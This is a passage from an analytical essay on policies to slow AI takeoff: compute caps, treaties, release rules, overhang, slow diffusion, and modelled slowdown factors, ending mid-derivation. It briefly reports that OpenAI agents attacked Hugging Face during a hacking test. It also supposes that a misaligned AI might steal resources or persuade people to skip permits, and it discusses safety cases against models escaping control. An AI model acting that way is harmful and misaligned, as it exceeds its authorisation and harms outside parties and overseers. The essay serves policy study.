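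Without a limit on chips, developers could evade a limit on training by working in secret. The treaty therefore prohibits anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. This cap fits the treaty's training thresholds reasonably well. An H100 can do about $10^{15}$ operations a second. Sixteen of them, running at half that rate, would need about two weeks to reach the lower threshold and four years to reach the upper one. Inspectors would at first have physical access to the monitored chips, and later rely on tamper-resistant devices built into them.

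Better algorithms would let developers do more within the same limits, so the treaty also restricts research that leads towards superintelligence or would make cheating harder to detect. Inspectors would enforce these restrictions through interviews and whistleblowers, which are much weaker checks than counting chips.

Scher and colleagues believe the treaty would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but they see no political will for it now. They accept that countries would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspectors would see some sensitive information, and there would be some risk of authoritarian abuse. They want the halt to begin before AI can automate AI research. A halt that early would postpone the start of takeoff, but it would lengthen takeoff only if countries later lifted the limits gradually.

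### How much time, and for what

The most restrictive proposal in American politics is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause the development of advanced AI until comprehensive federal regulations are in place, Common Dreams reported. The pause would give officials time to write those regulations, while the ban is permanent because Sanders and Casar don't want anyone to build superintelligence.

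MIRI would allow superintelligence eventually. Scher and colleagues want the halt to provide time for research on how to avoid building misaligned AI, and they would keep it in place until that problem is solved.

The AI Futures Project and MIRI favor similar first steps. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate a slowdown like Plan A or a halt like MIRI's. He would resume development only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as the United States could manage without losing the race. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years.

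Amodei rejects a pause for three reasons: authoritarian states must not get there first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. His September essay called for embedded evaluators, joint limits on the pace, safety talks with China, and continued export controls on chips. In November he outlined legislation with mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, the waiting period, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance further. He wants the extra time so that safety work can keep up.

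Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Such a pause would remove the objection about authoritarian states, so the answer would show how much weight the other two reasons carry. He also points out that Amodei wants federal law to leave companies' existing liability for harm intact, so the new rules would supplement the slower controls that take effect after something has gone wrong. Charlie Bullock of LawAI doubts that Anthropic will fight for any of this, because the only federal bill it had lobbied for would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models.

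Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, published their own proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Their proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calls for limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards, beginning with the ability to monitor what its models are doing. After that, Altman and Brockman want society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence.

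Altman and Brockman would set the thresholds mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so lower is better. The limit would apply to the results of development, not the inputs. They don't give a figure for any threshold or name an organisation to enforce one. In June, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed an international organisation that could slow frontier development when needed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* (2026).

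The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, is the most reluctant of the group to slow AI research. Its researchers Fist and Khan want the government to prepare now, but to slow automated AI research only if it passes thresholds that indicate severe risk. Companies would then move staff and chips into safety research, defences against cyberattacks and disease, and spreading existing AI through the economy. They argue that innovation as a whole need not slow down, because the same resources would produce inventions in other fields.

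In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026), Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks, so they favour steps that would be worth taking even if the danger proves small. One of their motives is to prevent worse policy, since they think frightened politicians without a prepared plan might pass crude laws, such as a ban on new data centres.

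Much of the disagreement is over how long it would take to make advanced AI safe. If a year or two is enough, American rules might provide that time, since the United States has some lead and could use it to slow down. If it takes decades, no country's lead is long enough, and only an international agreement could provide the time. Lifland can therefore support most of Amodei's list and still consider the plan inadequate.

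### Whether to limit inputs or demand proof of safety

Amodei and OpenAI would both make progress depend on evidence that a model is safe. In the usual version, a developer has to make a convincing argument, called a safety case, that its model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors are not convinced, the developer must stop until it has dealt with their concerns. Amodei wants the government to be able to block a model's internal use and training as well as its release, through a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary decisions.

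In theory, a limit on risk is better than a compute cap, which slows harmless and dangerous progress equally. Lifland and colleagues note that, unlike a cap, a limit on risk would reward companies for switching to safer algorithms even if these were ten times less efficient. It would also let AI advance as long as the evidence of safety was strong, which would leave more time to use capable models for safety research.

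Westover has two main objections. He first argues that blocking only the dangerous models would be a mistake, even with a magic box that could tell whether releasing or using a given model would cause direct harm. Spies could steal a company's methods before it built anything dangerous, and someone else could then build it. A government that waits for a dangerous model also risks stopping too late. And other countries have less reason to believe a promise to stop later than a stop now that involves real sacrifice.

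His other objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on their own judgement while companies pressed them for approval, and he expects the auditors to give way. Dangerous development would then continue with official approval. He acknowledges that auditors could also err by holding AI back for too long.

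A compute cap needs judgement too, because auditors have to decide which jobs count as capabilities research. But misclassifying a few jobs only lets AI advance slightly faster than the law intended, while wrongly accepting a safety case may let a company start using a model that nobody can control. This is a good reason to prefer the cap when officials must write rules quickly and enforce them with little experience.

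This reason weakens once the science of risk assessment improves. In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that their best guess at the ideal system was a legal limit on risk, enforced by independent assessors. They treated caps and waiting periods as imperfect substitutes until that system was ready. Their example limit was a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, which compounds to about 11% over a year. Few people would accept that, so a government would still have to decide how much risk is tolerable.

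The two approaches can also work together, with a cap to slow development generally and a power to block individual models. Lifland expects bitter disputes over any decision to block a model, but he supports giving the government that power because he trusts the companies even less to weigh the risks for the public.

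## The view that early restraint makes the later takeoff faster

A compute cap slows AI only while it is in force. If developers keep buying chips in the meantime, they may be able to catch up within months of the cap ending. The unused capacity they build up is called an overhang, and some critics of a pause argue that it would make takeoff faster and more dangerous than if governments had done nothing.

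The idea predates the current AI boom. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Anders Sandberg (2010) summarised a talk he had given with Carl Shulman. If hardware is what holds AI back, the first human-level AI will need about the largest computer its makers can afford, leaving little spare capacity to run more copies. If missing ideas hold AI back, hardware keeps improving while researchers look for them, so once they succeed they can immediately run many copies, or much faster ones. An early takeoff should therefore start more slowly than a late one.

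Sandberg and Shulman considered a delay that nobody chose. The same reasoning applies when a government causes the delay by restricting training but not hardware.

### The 2023 pause debate

Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) applied the argument to policy during a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum. She noted that most proposals for a pause would not restrict hardware research, because gamers and scientists use similar chips and a ban would be unpopular. From 2006 to 2021, the computing power a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, developers could immediately train far more powerful models.

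She thought lifting the pause gradually would only partly help, because the hardware developers could legally use would still improve faster than it would have without a pause. She also doubted that governments would manage a gradual exit. Countries outside the pause would keep working on AI, and as they caught up, voters and companies would press governments to end the pause quickly.

Belrose attributes almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment to fast takeoff. When progress is gradual, developers can correct each model's faults before building the next and use well-tested models to help align new ones, but a sudden jump skips the intermediate models. A pause would also confine safety researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, then the leading model, and she thinks safety research achieved little before it had capable models to study.

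Two of her premises have weakened since 2023. A pause today would leave researchers with models that already do a good deal of AI research, so they would have much more to study. She also assumed takeoff would be slow by default, but half of Davidson's simulated takeoffs lasted less than three years without any pause. If takeoff would be that fast anyway, a jump at the end of a pause would make less difference.

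A commenter on the essay agreed that stopping temporarily and then removing all limits would make a fast takeoff more likely, but objected that her argument seemed to count against any slowdown, even an effective one. Other participants wanted much longer restrictions. According to Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, Rob Bensinger defended a halt that might last a few decades, until computers became so powerful that people could train dangerous AI on almost anything. An overhang matters less to someone who wants to keep the restriction until researchers have solved the safety problem, but only if governments keep it that long.

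### Two conditions for an overhang

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives two conditions that must both hold for a limit on training compute to lead to faster progress later. First, the limit must end suddenly, or developers must find a way round it. Second, developers must then be able to catch up with where they would have been without the limit.

A limit could end suddenly if it expired without being renewed, or if a court struck it down. A legislature might also repeal it if a rival country's breakthrough caused alarm, as the Soviet Sputnik satellite did in the United States in 1957. A limit that stays in force and can't be evaded leaves developers with capacity they can't use.

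It is less clear how far developers could catch up. At one extreme, underlying progress continues during the cap, and once it lifts, developers jump to the level they would have reached without it. At the other, they resume at the old speed from where they stopped, so a two-year cap leaves them two years behind permanently. AI Impacts expects an outcome between the two.

Developers are unlikely to catch up fully after a cap, because they learn from each training run how to do a larger one. Better models also lead to further progress by bringing in revenue, attracting researchers, producing useful data and speeding up research. A cap weakens all of these effects, so some of the progress it prevents is lost.

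But developers can keep finding better algorithms under a cap. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examines how many known techniques developers could still have discovered with only small training runs or little hardware. It concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Developers would then have better methods ready for their first large run, which would make catching up easier. The conclusion is less certain for future techniques because some improvements become possible or worthwhile only at larger scale, as AI Impacts notes.

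The proposals for pacing AI differ a good deal in what they leave unused:

| Rule | What builds up while it applies | What a sudden end allows |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the size of training runs | Chips, and ideas that developers have tested only in small runs | Much larger training runs at once |
| Cap on the share of compute used for capabilities research | Chips that serve customers | A quick move of those chips back into research |
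| Waiting period | Models too new to use in research | Use of models at most one waiting period newer |
| Limit on the total stock of chips | Ideas, but few chips | Growth only as fast as factories and data centres allow |
| Release rule | Stronger models inside the company | A jump in impact, with little change in capability |

If the government dropped the nine-month wait that Lifland and colleagues suggest, researchers would gain access to models at most nine months newer. That could still be a large step near the end of a takeoff, when nine months might bring several generations of models.

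A limit on the chip stock leaves the smallest overhang of computing power, because new capacity takes years to build. Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years, and that Meta's planned Hyperion data centre will take four to five. The limit would have to cover manufacturing as well as installation, or companies could stockpile finished chips. AI Impacts thinks the overhang objection clearly fails for policies that make computing more expensive or slow the spread of ideas.

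### An example: a two-year cap

Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, the total stock will soon grow at about the same rate. The stock tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

Suppose the largest training run always uses the same share of the world's chips unless a law prevents it. Call the size of today's largest run 100, and suppose a government caps runs at that size for two years. The table compares having no cap with three ways of ending the cap.

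| | Today | After 1 year | Just before the cap ends | Just after it ends | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 100 | 250 | 625 | 625 | 1,563 | 3,906 |
| Cap ends suddenly | 100 | 100 | 100 | 625 | 1,563 | 3,906 |
| Government phases the cap out over two years | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 625 | 3,906 |
| Cap also freezes the chip stock | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 250 | 625 |

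If the restraint ends suddenly, the largest training run grows more than sixfold at once. The phase-out avoids that jump, but training runs then grow 6.25-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. Belrose is therefore right that it only spreads the overhang out. A four-year phase-out would slow this growth to about fourfold a year. If the government also freezes the chip stock, growth resumes at its old rate and developers stay two years behind.

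If software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, as Chan and colleagues assume, a sixfold jump in computing power is worth only about eight months of progress at the normal combined pace of chips and software. Software alone would improve about 40-fold in two years, and developers could use those gains in capped training runs as they found them. Only the gain from chips would arrive all at once, when developers finished one large training run, which takes about three months by Forethought's estimate.

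In this example, systems that would have arrived in the first two years are delayed by up to eight months. Later systems arrive almost on schedule, so society has less time to get used to the earlier ones. A temporary cap that ends suddenly therefore does little good if the dangerous systems are among the later ones, and it may do harm.

The result depends heavily on growth in chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, and at that rate a two-year cap would be followed by a 16-fold jump. But growth might slow under a cap, since companies that can't train larger models have less reason to buy chips. Longer caps are riskier because ten years of even 2.5-fold annual growth would multiply the stock almost 10,000-fold. Developers probably couldn't use all of that immediately, since they would have had no practice with anything close to that size.

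### What developers do with the extra chips

Developers can use the chips they accumulate during a delay for purposes other than a faster takeoff. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a takeoff that lasts 18 months at full speed while a developer's computing power doubles every six months. The developer normally uses half of its compute for capabilities research. If it starts a year late, it has four times as much compute, so it can keep to the original pace with an eighth of it and use the rest for safety research or customers.

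Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a figure taken from the AI Futures Project. The chance falls to 15% if the developer pauses for a year at the start, moves its research compute into safety, and then repeats the original path. It falls to 20% if a similar pause begins six weeks later and the developer then goes back to using half of its now larger stock of compute for capabilities research. In this model, most of the benefit of a pause remains even when the developer uses its new chips to go faster.

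The percentages come from assumptions, not measurements. They hold only if what researchers learn from early models still protects people from much stronger ones, and Belrose denies something close to this. Gan also finds that, with the usual amount of safety research, pausing after about month 16 of the 18 raises the risk, because the developer spends longer with a model that is already dangerous and little development remains for the new knowledge to make safer.

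Growing chip stocks can also make a pause more likely to collapse. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) considers a pause agreed between a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the follower secretly resumed development, it would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but less than six after two years of growth in computing power. As the leader's time to respond to cheating shrinks, both countries must spend more on monitoring. In the worked example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them after about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months.

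The two conditions for an overhang are therefore connected. The chips that would let a country catch up quickly also give its rival a reason to abandon the agreement early. Plan A includes a five-year pause, so it would need much cheaper monitoring or larger benefits from cooperation than this example assumes.

A member of the AI Futures Project who helped write Plan A concedes that a poorly run pause could use up political support and a country's lead while leaving more computing power for a faster takeoff later. Plan A still allows more data centres, partly so that developers have enough computing power to use safer but less efficient methods. To prevent a race if the deal broke down, each country would build its new data centres near the other's territory, where it could destroy them but not easily defend them. Neither government seems likely to agree to this.

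The same member guesses that the chance of a great future is 95% with a well-run ten-year slowdown, 50% with one enforced only by crude compute caps, and 20% with none. These guesses are rough, but they show that someone who takes the overhang seriously can still prefer a crude cap to no slowdown.

### Starting the explosion earlier

If a late takeoff is likely to be fast, one response is to start sooner. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, Forethought, 2025) suggests this as one of three ways to slow the period of fastest change. Developers could start the intelligence explosion earlier so that it takes longer. The leading country could build a large lead and use it to slow down at the critical time. Governments could also adopt rules that make sense for other reasons, such as mandatory safety tests before release, though these would probably need international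 agreement.

Their last suggestion assumes that the supply of software improvements is limited. Improvements that developers make now, at roughly human speed, will not be left for AI to make when it takes over the research. The software feedback loop can then make less progress before a shortage of chips slows it. People would also have longer to benefit from good AI advice before they faced the hardest decisions.

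The speed of takeoff depends heavily on how developers bring its start forward. In *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, capability depends on spending, hardware and software, and takeoff begins once their combined contribution reaches a fixed level. If developers reach that level sooner by spending more, more of the possible software improvements remain to be made. They also have a larger computer, on which they can run more AI researchers as soon as training ends. Tripling the rate at which developers use up the room for extra spending before takeoff raises its top speed from 24 to 52 factors of ten a year. These figures are illustrative, and much of the increase comes from the extra AI researchers. Without that effect, a comparable change raises the top speed only from 25.5 to 28.

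The model therefore supports MacAskill and Moorhouse when developers speed up by advancing software, but counts against speeding up by spending more. It also supports part of the case against a pause, because halting software research leaves more improvements for AI to find later. One reader objected that the model treats the room for extra spending as fixed, although chip factories add to it every year. If that room grows, spending sooner might use up some of the overhang before takeoff begins.

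An earlier start also leaves less time to prepare. Suppose takeoff would normally begin in three years and last one, but faster software progress makes it begin in one year and last two. Society gets twice as long to adapt during takeoff, but superintelligence arrives after three years instead of four. This is better only if the extra year with powerful AI is more valuable than the two years lost beforehand. AI Impacts considers time near the arrival of the most dangerous systems especially valuable, because researchers then know what those systems look like and can use strong models in their work. But treaties and new institutions can take years to set up, as MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves stress, and an earlier start would leave less time for that.

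The start of the takeoff also can't be brought forward as much as it could in 2025. Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and companies already have strong commercial reasons to improve their software quickly.

An agreement could still combine delay with early software progress. Under the Lightcone team member's alternative to Plan A, developers would use up software improvements while chips were scarce, and would have no large stockpile to switch on if the agreement ended. But those improvements would make every remaining chip more powerful, including any that a government failed to find.

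## The view that slow adoption and release rules are the effective brake

The proposals so far mostly limit what developers can build. But a new model changes little outside the company until people put it to use, which can take a long time. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor therefore argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, however fast the models improve. They call AI "normal" because they think it is a tool people can keep under control and that it will spread much as earlier tools did. They use the word for electricity and the internet too, so it doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

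Diffusion is the spread of a technology into actual use. Slow diffusion lengthens the impact takeoff. Whether it also slows capability growth depends on how much developers need paying customers.

### Why use lags behind capability

A better AI method has to become a product, and organisations then have to change how they work to benefit from it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that both steps are slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, a maker of hospital software, built a tool to detect sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, a clue that isn't available when the doctor hasn't yet noticed the illness.

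Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on statistical techniques that are decades old. Even when developers can improve a system by trial and error, safety limits how fast they can do it. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars, which also improve through practice, have taken more than two decades because developers could let them do only slightly more on the road each time.

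Regulators enforce some of this caution. The US Food and Drug Administration oversees medical devices, for example, and the EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk systems. But much of the delay has other causes. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers before it saved them much. A government can't rely on this kind of delay as it can on a licensing requirement, which stays in force until someone repeals it, because AI that could reorganise a business by itself might remove much of the delay.

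### Licensing, liability and the pace of judges

Rules on legal work could slow the adoption of AI in law for years. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes American laws that prohibit anyone without a licence from applying the law to a particular person's circumstances. It is unclear whether a chatbot that gives legal advice breaks these laws, so a company that offers one risks fines or even criminal charges. LegalZoom, which automates legal paperwork, has faced lawsuits over unlicensed practice since 2011 and changed its business model to settle one. Most states also restrict who may share in legal fees, which makes it harder for AI legal start-ups to raise money.

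States wrote these rules before today's AI arrived, to protect clients rather than to slow AI. More than 70% of Americans sued over a debt lose because they never respond, even though many of the claims have no merit and responding isn't complicated. AI could help these people respond, but the rules deter nonprofits from offering that help.

Wider use might not change much anyway. If both sides in a lawsuit have AI, each can file more documents and make the other spend more time answering them. Something similar may have happened when documents became digital. They became easier to search, but the average litigation costs of the largest American companies nearly doubled between 2000 and 2008. Curl and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on what caused the increase is limited.

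Human judges set another limit. Suppose a case takes ten months of lawyers' work and ten months of waiting for a judge. If AI makes the lawyers ten times faster, the case takes 11 months instead of 20. Even infinitely fast lawyers would save only one more month. Any process that includes a step people insist on doing themselves has a similar limit, and a legislature can extend that limit to other processes by requiring human approval.

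### How much American firms use AI

Surveys from 2025 support the expectation that AI will spread slowly. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* (January 2026) collected several of them, and The Indian Express' *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much* (February 2026) reported a similar result from the pollster Gallup. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, and *AI and Employment*, by the economist Alex Tabarrok (both August 2026), give newer Census figures.

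| What the survey measured | Earlier | Later | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI at work, from a Census survey of firms, weighted by employment | 12% | 11%, late 2025 | Mint |
| Americans who used generative AI at work | 46%, June 2025 | 37%, September 2025 | Mint |
| Working-age adults who used it at work every day | 12.1%, August 2024 | 12.6%, August 2025 | Mint |
| Employees whose workplace had integrated AI | About 38%, third quarter of 2025 | 38%, fourth quarter of 2025 | The Indian Express |
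| US firms using AI, from a Census survey | 18% | 22%, eight months later | Minneapolis Fed and Tabarrok |

The surveys ask different questions, so only the change within each row means much. Adoption levelled off or fell in 2025 and has since grown again, but most firms still don't use AI. Sam Altman has called the pace of diffusion "surprisingly slow". Firms that do use AI may not gain much from it yet. In a large survey by the National Bureau of Economic Research, 80% of firms said AI had no effect on their productivity or employment. Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo still saw no financial payoff outside the technology industry, though this is one economist's reading.

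The number of people who use AI can overstate how much they use it and understate how much developers earn from it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for at most 3.5% of all working hours. A few customers who use AI heavily can still pay developers a great deal. In January, Mint put the industry's AI revenue at about $50 billion a year. By the end of July, Anthropic's annualised revenue alone had passed $65 billion, according to a source cited by Reuters (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, August 2026). Slow adoption by ordinary firms has therefore not stopped the leading developers from earning large revenues.

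### How release rules affect research budgets

A release rule can slow research by delaying revenue, but how much depends on who finances the next model. Suppose a developer needs a year to train a model, sell it and buy the chips for its successor with the proceeds. If a safety review adds six months before each model goes on sale, four generations take six years instead of four. But if investors pay for the next model before the last one has earned anything, the developer can keep training on schedule, so capability grows as fast as before even though customers get each model six months late.

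The large developers are probably somewhere in between. Mint reported that big technology companies would spend $5 trillion on AI infrastructure by 2030, and would need about $650 billion a year in AI revenue to justify it. Investors are willing to pay years ahead of sales only because they expect the sales to come. They would probably tolerate a review of a few months, but an open-ended ban on selling the best models would be more likely to make them cut spending.

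In the short run, a release rule might speed up research, because a company that can't sell its new model could use the chips meant for serving customers to do research instead. If the company in Larsen and Dean's illustration moved all the chips that serve its customers into capabilities research, its research computing would grow by about 30%. This is an upper limit, because the company would want to keep selling its older models. A cap on research computing would prevent this increase.

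Release rules can also change which developers succeed. Cruise put its self-driving cars on the road more aggressively than Waymo and had a worse safety record. It then lost its licence, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a big part of why it fell behind. The prospect of losing access to the market gave its rivals a commercial reason to be careful. Developers of general AI would have the same reason only if they needed access to the market as much as a taxi company does.

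### What the public doesn't see

A developer can use a model internally before releasing it to the public. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, a seven-month delay that no law required. At the launch, OpenAI said its staff had already been using the model for programming and to help people evaluate AI outputs. A mandatory review would lengthen such delays if it took longer than the checks developers already make.

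A seven-month delay matters more when AI does much of the research. The jump Anthropic reported in AI's share of its research took only five months, so a public that sees only models from seven months ago could miss the whole change. If research then sped up, the same delay would hide even more progress.

Release rules don't necessarily expose the public to larger jumps in capability, though. If a rule delays every release by six months, models still arrive as often as before, and each improves on the last by the usual amount. The jumps grow when a rule makes developers release less often. Suppose a developer would normally release a model every three months, but reviews are so expensive that it submits only one model a year. The public then gets a year's progress at once. Regulators could reduce this risk by making reviews of small updates cheap and requiring developers to report what their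 unreleased models can do. Evaluators working inside the companies, as Amodei proposes, could check those reports.

Holding a model back is also of limited use once others can match it. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that the best models are at most a few months ahead of what is publicly available. One reason is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They have some sympathy for testing before release, because they think a delay of a few months can help if defenders use it to repair vulnerable systems. But they expect that a government trying to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation for longer would need more and more control over what people publish and build.

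Kapoor and Narayanan were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts that AI will change the labour market slowly but wants extraordinary government action against its dangers. They agree with him that slow diffusion does not protect against misuse. A hospital has to retrain staff and satisfy regulators before it can rely on a new system, but a criminal can use a new hacking tool the day it appears. A brake on adoption can therefore delay AI's benefits more than some of its harms. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather strengthen society's defences, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and paying experts to find security flaws in hospitals and power grids.

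The two best-known advocates of this view don't want governments to use slow diffusion as a brake. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan advises policymakers to "improve resilience, promote diffusion". Someone who wants a longer takeoff can accept his account of why adoption is slow and conclude instead that governments should keep it slow.

### A takeoff inside a few companies

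All of these brakes act between a developer and its customers. A company that uses its own models to improve its own software doesn't need a professional licence, a hospital's approval or a judge's time. If this loop can sustain an intelligence explosion, the capability takeoff could be nearly over before slow adoption affected it.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, so the speed of progress in methods matters much less. This was more plausible in April 2025, before OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack showed that a developer can cause harm outside the company with a system it has never released. The agents were taking part in a test of their hacking skills, as METR described in its August 2026 investigation, and no customer had deployed them.

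The Knight First Amendment Institute essay also gives reasons to doubt that software research will suddenly accelerate. Developers already use AI heavily to build AI, so its role may keep growing gradually, with no moment when self-improvement begins. More research also doesn't always bring more new ideas. Johan Chu and James Evans analysed over a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas struggle more to break through in fields that publish more papers. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that AI research has this problem, since one design, the transformer, has dominated for most of a decade. But the finding concerns what human researchers read and cite, and a company with thousands of AI systems doing research could test the unfashionable ideas if it had enough chips.

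### Experiments, factories and power

A takeoff that began in software would have to reach the physical world before it could produce new medicines, weapons or chips. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra argues that people who agree about when human-level AI will arrive often disagree about this later step. On the fast view, AI becomes vastly superhuman within months while physical technology hardly changes, and then produces centuries' worth of inventions in months or less. On the slow view, AI cannot keep accelerating until machines also do the physical work of making chips and everything else AI depends on. Outsiders would see signs of this slower takeoff earlier, though the world would still become unrecognisable within years. Many sceptics expect no takeoff at all.

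Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, tried to measure how far experiments would slow a very intelligent AI. In his simulation, an agent picks ideas and tests them. Its intelligence, β, is the probability that it identifies the best idea available. Otherwise it picks one at random. If a share r of the ideas would work, the chance of picking one that does is

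$$\pi = \beta + (1-\beta)\,r$$

Suppose one idea in ten would work. An agent with β = 0.9 picks a good one 91% of the time, and an agent with β = 0.1 does so 19% of the time, so the first finds good ideas 4.8 times as fast. As good ideas become rarer, this ratio rises towards a limit of nine.

The length of each test matters even more. An agent that always chose the best idea finished in 9.4 units of time when each test took one unit, as it might in a purely digital field, and in 902 units when each test took 100, as it might in a laboratory.

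Luuk also made some steps depend on slow authorisation. In the digital field, this cut the advantage of the agent with β = 0.9 over the one with β = 0.1 from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. Permits slow a clever agent proportionally more because its other steps take less time. If one company needs 100 days to develop a product and another needs ten, a 30-day permit raises their totals to 130 and 40 days, which shrinks a tenfold advantage to about threefold.

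These results follow largely from Luuk's assumptions. In his model, intelligence helps an agent choose tests but doesn't shorten them. But a superhuman AI might replace some experiments with calculations, or learn more from each one. Luuk also accepts that purely digital work largely escapes the bottleneck, and much of AI research is digital. A waiting period on internal use would add an authorisation delay to that research, which no ordinary regulation does now.

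Ordinary regulation has more influence over the chip loops than over the software loop. Factories and data centres need land, building permits and a lot of electricity, and officials can delay any of these without understanding how the AI works. If the software loop dies out, which Forethought considers about as likely as not, slow permits would lengthen the capability takeoff as well as the impact takeoff. If it doesn't, slow permits would still delay what a superhuman AI could build.

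That holds only while people and machines obey the rules. A misaligned AI might steal what it needed or persuade someone to skip a required permit. A government could also waive its own requirements for a project it considered urgent, most likely a military one. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis.

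## How much time compute caps and waiting periods would buy

Compute caps and waiting periods would slow the research an AI company does on its own chips, which permits and cautious customers hardly affect. Several modellers have estimated the delay, and for the rules now under discussion their figures run from two or three days to about a year. Much deeper cuts in compute might cause a delay of several years.

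### A tenfold cut in research compute

The analysis that found a sixfold slowdown from a tenfold cut in R&D compute assumes that the company cuts experiments, automated researchers and training runs in the same proportion. The sixfold figure is a median, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. If the cut comes two years before AI fully automates coding, when human researchers still do more of the work, the median drops to about five.

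"Six times slower" compares two developers whose chips and staff stop growing at the moment of the cut. One keeps all its research chips and the other keeps a tenth of them. A stretch of takeoff that takes the first developer a year takes the second six years. A developer that kept adding chips would be faster than either, so a deep, permanent cut could leave a developer more than six times slower than an unrestricted rival.

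The later the cut comes, the fewer years of delay it causes, because less of the takeoff remains to be slowed. One reader of the analysis had used similar assumptions about software to model military strikes that destroyed 90% of the leading developer's compute and damaged the chip supply. In that model, early strikes delayed superintelligence by about 7.5 years, while strikes just before its training finished delayed it by six months.

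Takeoff models that apply today's software efficiency to all past training compute handle the tenfold cut badly. If a modeller applies the cut to total past compute, the company's best model instantly loses nine tenths of its effective compute. If the modeller only slows the total's growth, every new algorithm improves models that the company trained years ago, and the cut slows progress by at most half. The analysis avoids both errors.

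### Deriving the slowdown factor

The factor of six comes from a simulation, but a short derivation gets close to it. Write E for the effective compute accumulated in the developer's best model, T for the training operations its chips perform in a year, and S for software efficiency. Then

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = T\,S$$

Dividing by E gives the relative growth rate of capability, TS/E. Better software (a higher S) raises this rate, and a larger E lowers it. If T stays fixed, E and S end up growing by the same percentage each year, because when S grows faster than E, S/E rises and E's growth rate increases until it matches that of S.

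A cut in T therefore slows E the most at first. With a tenth of the training, E initially grows a tenth as fast. Its growth then partly recovers, until it again matches the growth of software, which the cut has also slowed.

By the growth law for software, S grows at the relative rate R/S^β, where R is research effort and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose the cut divides research effort by f. Compare the two developers when each has reached the same E, and call the ratio of their growth rates N, the slowdown factor. The growth law gives

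$$N = f\left(\frac{S_{\text{cut}}}{S_{\text{full}}}\right)^{\beta}$$

Each developer's growth rate equals TS/E, so its software efficiency equals its growth rate times E/T. The developer with fewer chips has a growth rate N times lower and a T that is k times lower. Hence

$$\frac{S_{\text{cut}}}{S_{\text{full}}} = \frac{k}{N}$$

Putting this into the first equation gives $N^{1+\beta} = f\,k^{\beta}$, or

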